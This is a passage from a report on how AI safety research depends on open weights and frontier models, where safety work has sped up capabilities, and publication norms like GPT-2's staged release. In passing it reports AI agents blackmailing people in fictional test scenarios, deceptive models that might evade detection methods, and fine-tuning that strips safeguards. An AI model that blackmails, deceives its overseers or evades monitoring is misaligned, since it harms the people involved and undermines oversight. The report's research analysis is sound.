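Interpretability researchers, who examine the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its answers, need the model's weights. People who retrain a model to see whether its safeguards survive usually need them too. Behavioural tests, such as giving a model an opportunity to lie and seeing whether it does, require only being able to run the model. Theorists who prove results about which goals are safe to give a machine don't need the weights or a running model, though their proofs may build on published papers.

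Access to a closed model is still a poor substitute for having a copy. Developers withdraw old versions, and CSET points out that nobody can then replicate findings based on them. A researcher who has downloaded the weights can repeat the test years later. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's safety claims, but they would need the data and training code as well to reproduce the training. Someone studying why a model learned to deceive people may therefore need the data and code too.

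### How researchers use open weights

CSET's October 2025 study looked at how much weights matter in practice. The researchers chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned each family in the title or abstract. They found 258 uses that required a model's weights. These came from 242 papers, since some papers used more than one family. The researchers sorted the uses into classes and compared them with the uses in 137 papers on closed models.

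| Use of the model | Does it require weights? |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, to add general knowledge | Yes |
| Compression, to make the model cheaper to run | Yes |
| Combination with other models | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking, to see how well chips run the model | Yes |
| Other modification of the model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) | Usually |
| Examination of the model's internals | Usually |
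| Prompting | No |

The papers on closed models relied almost entirely on prompting, so access to weights clearly makes a wider range of research possible. But much of that additional research isn't about safety. People compress models, combine them and test them on different chips mainly to make them cheaper or more capable, though safety researchers also do some of this, for instance to check whether a compressed model keeps its safeguards. Safety researchers most need to fine-tune and examine models, and capability researchers fine-tune models all the time. CSET's study therefore doesn't show that safety research benefits more than capability research. CSET also selected the 258 cases because they depended on weights, so the study can't show how much research depends on weights overall.

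Nearly 90 percent of the papers had an author at an academic institution, and about half had one at a company. CSET cautions that academics are more likely to publish their work. Most of the models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one AI chip or a small cluster. Many universities couldn't run a frontier-sized model even if they had the weights, so releasing a large model may help them less than releasing a small one.

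### How much safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic has long said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. Critics reply that most of this research can be done with theory and older models, and that the claim is an excuse to build more powerful AI. An online analysis from 2026 tested both views using 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field.

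A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each contribution from 1 to 4 using written criteria. A theoretical result that involved no AI model scored 1, and a result established on small or old models scored 2. A contribution scored 3 if stronger models had improved it but the main result also held for weaker ones, and 4 only if the main result required a frontier model. There was enough evidence to score 477 of the contributions. The last column of the table covers the top quarter by citations per year.

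| What the main result required | All 477 | The 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model (score 4) | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| No frontier model, but stronger models helped (score 3) | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Neither (scores 1 and 2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, scored 4 because OpenAI had demonstrated it only on o1, before o1's release. A study of whether AI agents would blackmail people scored 3. It tested the leading models of the time, but the weaker DeepSeek R1 also blackmailed people in 79 percent of trials of the main scenario.

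The subfields differed in how much they relied on stronger models. Stronger models had helped with 62.5 percent of the work on evaluations and benchmarks. Control and monitoring, which studies how to supervise models that may be working against their supervisors, had the largest share of contributions that required a frontier model, at 8.9 percent. This makes sense, because such supervision is hard to test on a model too weak to evade it. In interpretability, 86.5 percent of the 104 contributions needed neither a frontier model nor help from a stronger one, and the same was true of all 43 theory contributions.

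The scores are only roughly reliable. The analyst scored ten papers by hand and matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score on five. The other five scores differed by one point, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was higher in four of those cases. None of the ten papers had a score of 4, so this check doesn't test the accuracy of the 2.7 percent figure. But when the analyst loosened the criteria for high scores, only 5 percent of a sample of 100 papers scored 4. It seems safe to conclude that few published safety results have required a frontier model, but the distinction between a score of 2 and a score of 3 is unclear.

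Missing research is a bigger problem. The data exclude unpublished work inside the leading companies, which is likely to depend most on frontier models. They also exclude projects that outsiders never started because they couldn't get a frontier model's weights. If there had been 20 such projects, the share requiring a frontier model would have been 33 out of 497, or 6.6 percent.

### What this implies for publication

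These scores measure how much safety research depends on capable models, not how much it depends on publication. Interpretability researchers, for example, seldom need the best model, but they do need access to a model's weights. One paper that scored 2 tested a way to defend models against unforeseen failures, partly on a small version of Llama 2. That test required no better model, but it was possible only because Meta had released Llama 2. Many of the papers in the 64.4 percent may therefore have been impossible without open publication.

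The analyst also recorded which kinds of model researchers had used, where this was known.

| Models used | 330 papers | The 93 most cited |
|---|---|---|
| Both open and closed | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Open only | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Closed only, through an API | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Closed only, inside the developer | 1.8% | About 3% |

Ninety percent of these papers used at least one open model. Without any released weights, up to 90 percent of the papers would have had to use something else, and most interpretability researchers outside the companies would have been limited to models they could train themselves. If developers had kept only their frontier weights secret and left older open models available, then judging by the scores, about 3 percent of the contributions would have been at risk, and more would have been weaker or less realistic. So safety research seems to depend far more on having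 reasonably good open models than on having the newest model open.

Evaluations gain the most from stronger models, but they often require only the ability to run a model, which a developer can sell without releasing anything. Keeping weights secret therefore hinders much of this work less than it hinders other safety research. An important exception is research on what a criminal could do with a model after retraining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests under malicious fine-tuning to assess the worst-case risk of an open-weight model, and outsiders can't run these tests properly through a restricted API.

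Even when a project requires a frontier model, releasing the weights speeds it up only by the time until a comparable open model appears. Outsiders who wanted to try deliberative alignment on a model like o1 could use R1 about four months after o1 was announced, so releasing o1's weights at the announcement would have brought their work forward by at most that long. This assumes that some developer keeps releasing strong open models; if all of them stopped, the wait could be indefinite.

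The analysis is less informative about the publication of methods. A paper on how a frontier model was trained might help theorists choose realistic assumptions, or help interpretability researchers guess what to look for, but no score measures these benefits.

### How far behind the frontier published tests are

Researchers who could pay for access to the best models often test weaker ones. In *Frontier Lag* (posted May 2026, revised September 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 such papers. For the 12,668 with usable data, they used Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare the best model each paper tested with the best model available to the public at the time.

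The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common choice in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

The size of the gap depends heavily on assumptions about when testing took place. Only 18.4 percent of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a score for the model, it was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Researchers who record the date may be more careful in other ways, so this group isn't necessarily typical.

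The gap grew by about 4 points a year, which could happen without researchers getting slower. If they always test models that are nine months old, they will be about 5 points behind when the frontier improves by 7 points a year, and about 10 points behind when it improves by 14.

The same problem could affect safety evaluations, though Gringras and Salahshoor didn't study these as a separate field or estimate how the gap affects them. Suppose a model needs a score of 150 to carry out a certain cyberattack, and the best model on sale scores 155. A team that tests a model with a score of 145 will correctly report that it failed. A reader who takes this as a result about AI in general will conclude that the danger lies in the future, even though anyone can already buy a model capable of the attack. Readers can also overestimate the danger if researchers find a weakness that newer models no longer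 have.

Readers often can't correct for this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts present their conclusions as being about AI in general instead of the models tested. Of the full texts they analysed on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2 percent reported whether that feature was on. Such settings can greatly affect results. In an illustrative calculation by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine downgrades, such as switching to an older model or taking away its tools, reduce a score on a coding test from 80.8 percent to 9.9 percent. Only three of the nine steps came from direct measurements on that test, and these also involved changes of model, so the total is a rough guess. A safety test with a similarly weak setup could miss most of what a model can do.

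More open weights would do little to close this gap, because Gringras and Salahshoor measured it against models that were already available to the public. They suggest that research funders pay for API access and that researchers report exactly which model they tested and how. They didn't measure the further gap that secrecy creates between the best public model and whatever developers are using internally.

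### Whether open models favour safety

Some people in the field argue that releasing weights helps safety research more than capability research. Capability researchers at the frontier want to build the next model, and a finished one helps them little, especially if it is behind their own. Safety researchers often want to know whether a trained model has some property, such as honesty, which they can study directly in a released model. A release could therefore bring safety milestones forward while hardly affecting the frontier, which would make D positive. Safety research may also gain more because it is a smaller field with more easy discoveries left to make.

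This argument applies to finished models. Publishing a training method has nearly the opposite effect, since it tells capability researchers how to build something and gives safety researchers nothing new to examine. The argument is also strongest for models that others have already surpassed. For models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, though this depends on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Most published safety work hasn't needed frontier models, so weaker open models could provide much of the research benefit at lower risk. This is one reason for proposals to require developers to release small models.

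One objection is that people also use open models for capability research. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), reports that closed developers frequently adopt techniques that others worked out on open models. A release that teaches the leading companies nothing directly can therefore still help them a year later, once outsiders have found a better way to fine-tune or compress the model, and it helps followers sooner. If the leaders are being careful with a dangerous capability and some of the followers aren't, how fast the followers advance may matter more for safety than how fast the leaders do.

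Safeguards are also much weaker once a model's weights are public. The 2025 update cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. Some newer defences last longer, but the Singapore Consensus notes that even the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out research that could strengthen safeguards, including work on better defences against tampering. Such work is safety research, but much of it is necessary only because developers release weights, so it would be odd to count all of it as a benefit of openness. It would still have some value without open models, since thieves can steal the weights of closed ones.

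Another objection is that the most serious risks may appear only in the most capable models, so research on weaker ones could miss them. The blackmail study is some evidence against this, because a model below the frontier showed the same behaviour. But researchers can make that comparison only for known dangers. A method for catching deceptive models may work well on every open model but fail on a model capable enough to detect it.

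The number of papers is a poor measure of how much they reduce risk. Of the 477 contributions in the analysis, 13 required a frontier model. If each of those 13 reduced risk 20 times as much as the average of the others, together they would account for 36 percent of the total reduction. Nobody knows the right multiple. Citations suggest that it is above one, since the share requiring a frontier model is higher among the most cited work, but researchers may just cite papers on famous models more often.

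## When published safety research advances capabilities

Safety papers can also help capability researchers. A method for making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful and easier to sell, and a study of how a model works inside can suggest a better design. A technique for checking a model's answers can become a training signal. For example, researchers proposed "scalable oversight" as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), people increasingly use the term for step-by-step feedback that makes models better at mathematics.

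### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. A person compares two attempts by a model at a task and picks the better one. Researchers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. This lets people teach a model a goal that they can recognise but can't write down as a formula.

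The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that a 2017 prototype with language models did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first version of the method for language models in 2019. A follow-up project made the method nearly ready for commercial use, and part of the team went on to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, launched that November, used the same approach and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

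Christiano still defends the work. RLHF was meant as a first step towards supervising systems whose actions people can't easily judge, and several more ambitious proposals build on it, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He also thinks it is hard to persuade anyone to work on the ways RLHF might fail before RLHF exists. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020; 0.3 percent of those four years is about four days.

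Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared, disputed this in the comments. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of total AI investment, as Habryka broadly defined it, and that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks.

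So they disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT without RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models had become. He had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the second was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. But text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, because OpenAI had trained it on answers that people had rated highly. The comparison therefore can't show how good a chatbot OpenAI would have had if nobody had worked on human feedback.

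Habryka found support for his view in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

### How soon others would have found it

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and pointed to John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if warned that it would speed up commercial AI. He also noted that no other company focused on capabilities had implemented RLHF by then, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. This could mean that RLHF would have taken a long time to rediscover, or that companies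 saw no need for it until their language models were good enough to sell.

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the work on RLHF was neutral at best if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful otherwise. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science is to make things happen sooner. He is right, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If others would have found RLHF a year later, the early work could have brought both safety research and capabilities forward by at most a year.

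Christiano's defence therefore depends on whether safety researchers used the head start more than companies did. He says they had RLHF before it became commercially important. But one of his own concessions weakens his case more than anything the critics said about ChatGPT. He concedes that most of the follow-up safety methods didn't work well on GPT-3 and only started working on later models, so researchers could have waited.

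Most of the argument that safety research advances capabilities is about doing the research rather than publishing it. OpenAI could have used RLHF in ChatGPT even if it had kept the method secret. DeepMind's researchers had helped invent the method and Anthropic's founders knew it from OpenAI, so the companies that needed the paper were those further behind.

### Publishing interpretability findings

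Interpretability research raises a similar worry, that understanding a model better also helps people improve it. The online essay *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* documents an example. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. That December another group published H3 (short for Hungry Hungry Hippos), a design that can replace most of the Transformer's attention mechanism. Attention needs about 100 times as much computation for a text ten times as long, but the increase with H3 is much smaller. H3's designers credited the Anthropic paper with inspiring their account of how a small attention model solves a memory task. The designers of Hyena, which built on H3, also thanked interpretability researchers.

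The essay doubted that designs of this type would ever be the state of the art. One commenter added that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that none, to the commenter's knowledge, had been used in the best models. H3 has had more influence than these remarks suggest. AI21 Labs' Jamba models, for example, combine Transformer layers with layers of Mamba, whose design is partly based on H3. It is unclear how much of this influence is due to the induction-heads paper.

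*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. Much of that study was informal analysis, quite unlike most published interpretability research, so it is good evidence that understanding models helps capabilities but weaker evidence that safety researchers' papers do.

People who want interpretability researchers to publish less argue that both safety and capabilities research can use a given finding, but capabilities research will benefit first because it has more people and an easier problem. A commenter on the case study objects that the easier problem may gain less from each finding. Another way to improve a model adds little if many already exist, while a workable safety method could be hugely valuable if hardly anyone knows how to make a model safe.

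General research is more likely than research aimed at a specific safety question, such as what a model values, to uncover problems that nobody knew to look for. This is a reason to reject some people's proposal to publish only the targeted research and keep general findings private. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* would withhold a finding only if there was a specific reason to expect it to advance capabilities. That seems a better rule than suspicion of the whole field, because there are so few documented cases of safety research advancing capabilities.

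### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Individual cases can't show how far progress in safety and capabilities overlaps in general. Ren and colleagues tested something related: whether models that are more capable overall also do better on safety tests.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because its scores were more spread out. Then they found the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights,

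capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single number accounted for 71 percent of the variation between the models. It was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, the strongest model listed, and −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is

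ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 that they are reversed. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
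|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
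| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model and present the improvement as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

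A safety property can matter even when scores on it correlate highly with capability scores. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in some ways, even if the improvement came only from broader knowledge. A high correlation also doesn't prove that safety research advances capabilities, because it comes from comparing different models and doesn't show what made any of them better. To find that out, a researcher would have to apply a safety method to one model and check whether its capability score rose as well. A low correlation doesn't show that a safety test is good.

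Some safety tests also measure capabilities by construction. The Brier score, for example, is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 95 percent confident in every answer and right 95 percent of the time, and another is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, where lower is better, also includes a term for uncertainty. That term is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the first model and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model scores better. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure without the uncertainty term correlated at only 0.20.

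The correlations also affect how much a safety paper is worth. If bigger models will have some desirable property anyway, a paper on how to achieve it only makes that property available sooner.

### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, partly confirms these results. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed 48 of them. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same property, although the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report, was more strongly related to reasoning than to other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can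 get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also examined the effect of scoring format, which Ren and colleagues hadn't. Whether two tests used the same format, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI model, was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they covered the same subject. Some of the high correlations in the table may therefore reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

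The pattern is less consistent for agents, which act instead of just answering. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with more general knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60), worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and hardly different at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). The blackmail correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues went from 21 models to 40. Two of their safety tests appeared to trade off against each other with seven models (−0.64), but that correlation vanished with 18. Correlations from a few dozen models, including those of Ren and colleagues, are best treated as approximate.

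Incapable agents can also look safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating agents in 700 risky situations, such as a screen asking for payment. One of them, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action 90.5 percent of the time but chose the safe one only 19 percent of the time. In the other cases where it avoided the unsafe action, it did nothing useful. Across the eight agents, general ability correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but at only 0.24 with choosing safely when they did. Such an agent could therefore look less safe on a test that counts only harm as it became more capable, even if its judgement had not changed.

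### The case for publishing nothing

In a LessWrong post titled *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) drew the most radical conclusion from the overlap between safety and capabilities research.

1. Building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that does what we want is much harder than building just any superintelligence.
2. Many more people are trying to build just any superintelligence, and they have far more money and chips.
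3. Hardly any research helps only with alignment, because a design for an aligned system is usually a few changes away from an unaligned one.
4. People who worry about alignment tend to think more clearly, so they need other people's ideas less than capability researchers do.
5. What matters is that alignment is solved first, so research that helps capabilities more than alignment does harm, however small its effect.

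Leake concluded that researchers should share such ideas only in private with people they trust. Leake made an exception for some theoretical work, such as research on what goals an AI should have.

The last premise is close to this report's definition of the differential effect, and few of the people who replied objected to it. Most disputed the assumption that safety researchers' ideas would be much use to companies. They said that good capability ideas are rare, and that the valuable part is knowing which ones work, which takes experiments. An outsider who doesn't know what companies have tried will tend to overestimate how new an idea is. The fourth premise has little evidence, and one commenter thought the opposite more likely. Someone with a new training trick can check whether the model improves, but alignment researchers have few such tests and need colleagues to tell them when they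 are wrong.

Another reply compared the sizes of the two fields. If capability researchers outnumber equally good safety researchers by more than ten to one, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capability progress by less than 10 percent. The accidental help that companies get from safety papers must be much smaller. Secrecy could slow safety research by half. That figure is a guess, but a much smaller slowdown would still make secrecy harmful on balance. Suppose safety papers account for 1 percent of capability progress, and the safety and capability milestones are equally far away. Stopping publication then helps only if it slows safety research by less than about 1 percent. That seems very unlikely in a small field scattered across universities and institutes, whereas a large company can keep sharing ideas among its own staff.

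The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that every researcher contributes about the same amount. If one safety method in a hundred advances capabilities as much as RLHF did, the average contribution could be well above the estimate based on headcount. That is a reason to scrutinize the occasional paper that might describe such a method, but not to withhold the rest from publication.

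### Scoring a single paper

A rough score for one paper needs three pieces of information: how much capability work uses the result, how much safety work uses it, and each group's rediscovery lag, L. Citations give a first estimate of use, though they miss whatever companies don't publish. Let u be the fraction of L by which a group's milestone would slip without the result. If nothing could go ahead without it, u is 1. If another method would have done just as well, u is 0. Then

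D = u(safety) × L(safety) − u(capabilities) × L(capabilities)

If both groups have the same lag L, then D = L × (u(safety) − u(capabilities)). The lag then affects the size of the effect but not its direction, which depends on whether safety or capabilities research needed the result more.

The 2017 RLHF paper shows what this involves.

| | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Use in capability work | InstructGPT and ChatGPT relied on it, but imitating good answers might have worked nearly as well | Widely used, possibly replaceable |
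| Use in safety work | Debate and similar proposals build on it, but most didn't work until models improved | Widely used, not urgent |
| Rediscovery lag | Few other companies had adopted it by 2022, perhaps because they didn't need it yet | Unknown, perhaps one to five years |

Suppose the lag was two years for everyone. Christiano's estimate of about four days then implies that u(capabilities) was roughly 0.005, and the six-week midpoint of Habryka's four-to-eight-week estimate implies roughly 0.06. The research had a positive D if it brought the safety milestone forward by more than four days on the first estimate, or by more than six weeks on the second. The four-day threshold looks easy to exceed, since so much later safety work uses the method. Whether the research exceeded six weeks is less certain, because Christiano admits that safety researchers could have waited.

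These figures compare doing the research with not doing it. To score only the decision to publish, we have to assume that OpenAI and DeepMind would have had the method anyway. The leading companies would then have advanced almost as fast without the paper, so u(capabilities) is close to zero for them. Safety researchers elsewhere and companies further behind would have had to wait or reinvent the method. D for publishing is probably positive if the capability milestone is a new frontier model. It could be negative if the milestone is when many companies could build a chatbot like ChatGPT, although a paper on simulated robots and Atari games gave those companies only the basic method.

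## Rules for withholding capability research

Few safety papers help companies enough to justify secrecy, but capability research is a harder case. A developer that wants to withhold some of it has to decide what to release, when and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, treat these as separate choices. They also point out that researchers often omit details others would need to replicate their work, in many cases for practical or commercial reasons.

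### The main rules

In a staged release, a developer publishes a weak version of a model first and stronger ones later, watching how people use each version before releasing the next. A developer can also delay publishing the whole result. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and universities, lists several kinds of delay. The developer can announce a fixed date, which is the only option that commits it to publishing. It can also wait until protections are ready, wait for an event such as another group coming close to the same result, or just announce when it will reconsider.

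Review before publication gives people other than the researchers a say in the decision. Offering a model only through an interface, as with GPT-3, keeps the weights secret and lets the developer choose its customers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. The strictest rule is to keep a result private, which can mean never describing a method or never letting outsiders use a model.

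### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI combined several of these rules when it released GPT-2 in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam or abuse (Crootof, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*). It published a paper about the model immediately but released the weights in four steps.

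| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released (parameters) | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from the larger versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Early findings from outside partners, and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time between release steps to study risks and benefits. OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. Four universities and institutes also studied the models, including the full-size version before its release.

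Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. The three larger versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

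OpenAI's final detector caught about 95 percent of the largest version's text, but OpenAI thought a system in real use would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. A detector that misjudged 5 percent of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts, while one that misjudged 0.1 percent would flag 1,000.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done it. This doesn't show that the staged release prevented misuse. GPT-2 may not have been good enough to interest criminals, and a government planning a disinformation campaign would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a public forum.

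Others built similar models despite the delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University published a replication to show that a criminal could do the same. Because OpenAI had already described its method, these groups needed only data, code and computing power. The delay therefore mattered most to people who could have used the weights but not reproduced them. Larger language models were already public by the time OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, but it kept to its timetable to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

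*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as largely negative. Critics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his team released one in full, he argued that researchers needed access to them because they were dangerous.

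### Who should decide

After GPT-2, the Partnership on AI looked for a process that the whole field could use. In March 2019, it and OpenAI invited AI researchers to play the review panel of an imaginary company. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that refusing to publish might delay similar research by only months or years, so a panel should consider what protections people could build in that time. In a survey, 20 researchers disagreed about whether to keep publishing openly, introduce reviews or share results only within trusted groups, but they agreed that any restrictions should be the same across the field.

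Two years later, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders and conferences. Researchers should report more in their papers, including possible harms and the computing power they used, and should discuss such harms openly with colleagues. Research leaders should review the risks earlier in a project and praise people who point them out. Conferences should have reviewers check whether authors have thought about the consequences, and should set up a separate panel for papers that seem dangerous. The panel could propose removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

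Reporting computing power also shows how expensive a result would be to copy. The separate panel is meant to keep authors disclosing risks, since they would soon list fewer if reviewers rejected papers because of them. However, a conference can't stop a company from posting the same paper on its own website. The Partnership also suggested exploring an advisory body like the American board for biosecurity, but acknowledged that such a body's influence is uncertain. That board once recommended cutting parts of some research, then changed its mind after seeing a revised version, so nobody found out whether the researchers would have complied.

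Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), proposed that each leading developer set up a catastrophic-risk review board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read each paper's abstract, let harmless papers through and review the rest in full. They could recommend publishing the paper, withholding it or removing some details, such as those about training. Based on companies' 2022 publication rates, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review. Researchers would ideally consult the board before a large training run, because a finished result is harder to hold back.

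Such a board would understand the technical details better than most outsiders. But its members would be reviewing work that their employer wanted to publish, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation for saying no. Wasil and colleagues also let each company decide whether the board's recommendations are binding, and a board that can only advise seems unlikely to stop a lucrative release.

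Wasil and colleagues also propose "responsive release", in which researchers write up a risky finding, store it with a time stamp in a private archive, and publish it once another team has published something similar. They still get some credit for being first. The physicist Robert Hooke did much the same when he published his law of springs as an anagram. If every company followed this rule, each might wait for another to publish first. Wasil and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting researchers publish after a set time.

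Such an archive would also help measure the rediscovery lag, which is otherwise very hard to do. The time between storing a paper and the first matching publication would be an upper limit on the lag, because the other team may have had the result for a while before publishing it. After a few dozen cases, a company would know much better how long withholding a result keeps it from other teams.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

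A review board needs some way to predict who will benefit from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for research that people could deliberately misuse. Two of its factors concern attackers: whether they would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could apply it, which sometimes takes money, equipment and expertise beyond what the paper provides. The other three factors concern defenders: how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

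AI researchers on both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed their arguments from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker before the public. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the lessons of that field apply to AI, because many uses of AI exploit people's habits, which are harder to fix than code. Their example is a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

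| | Software flaw | Imitated voice |
|---|---|---|
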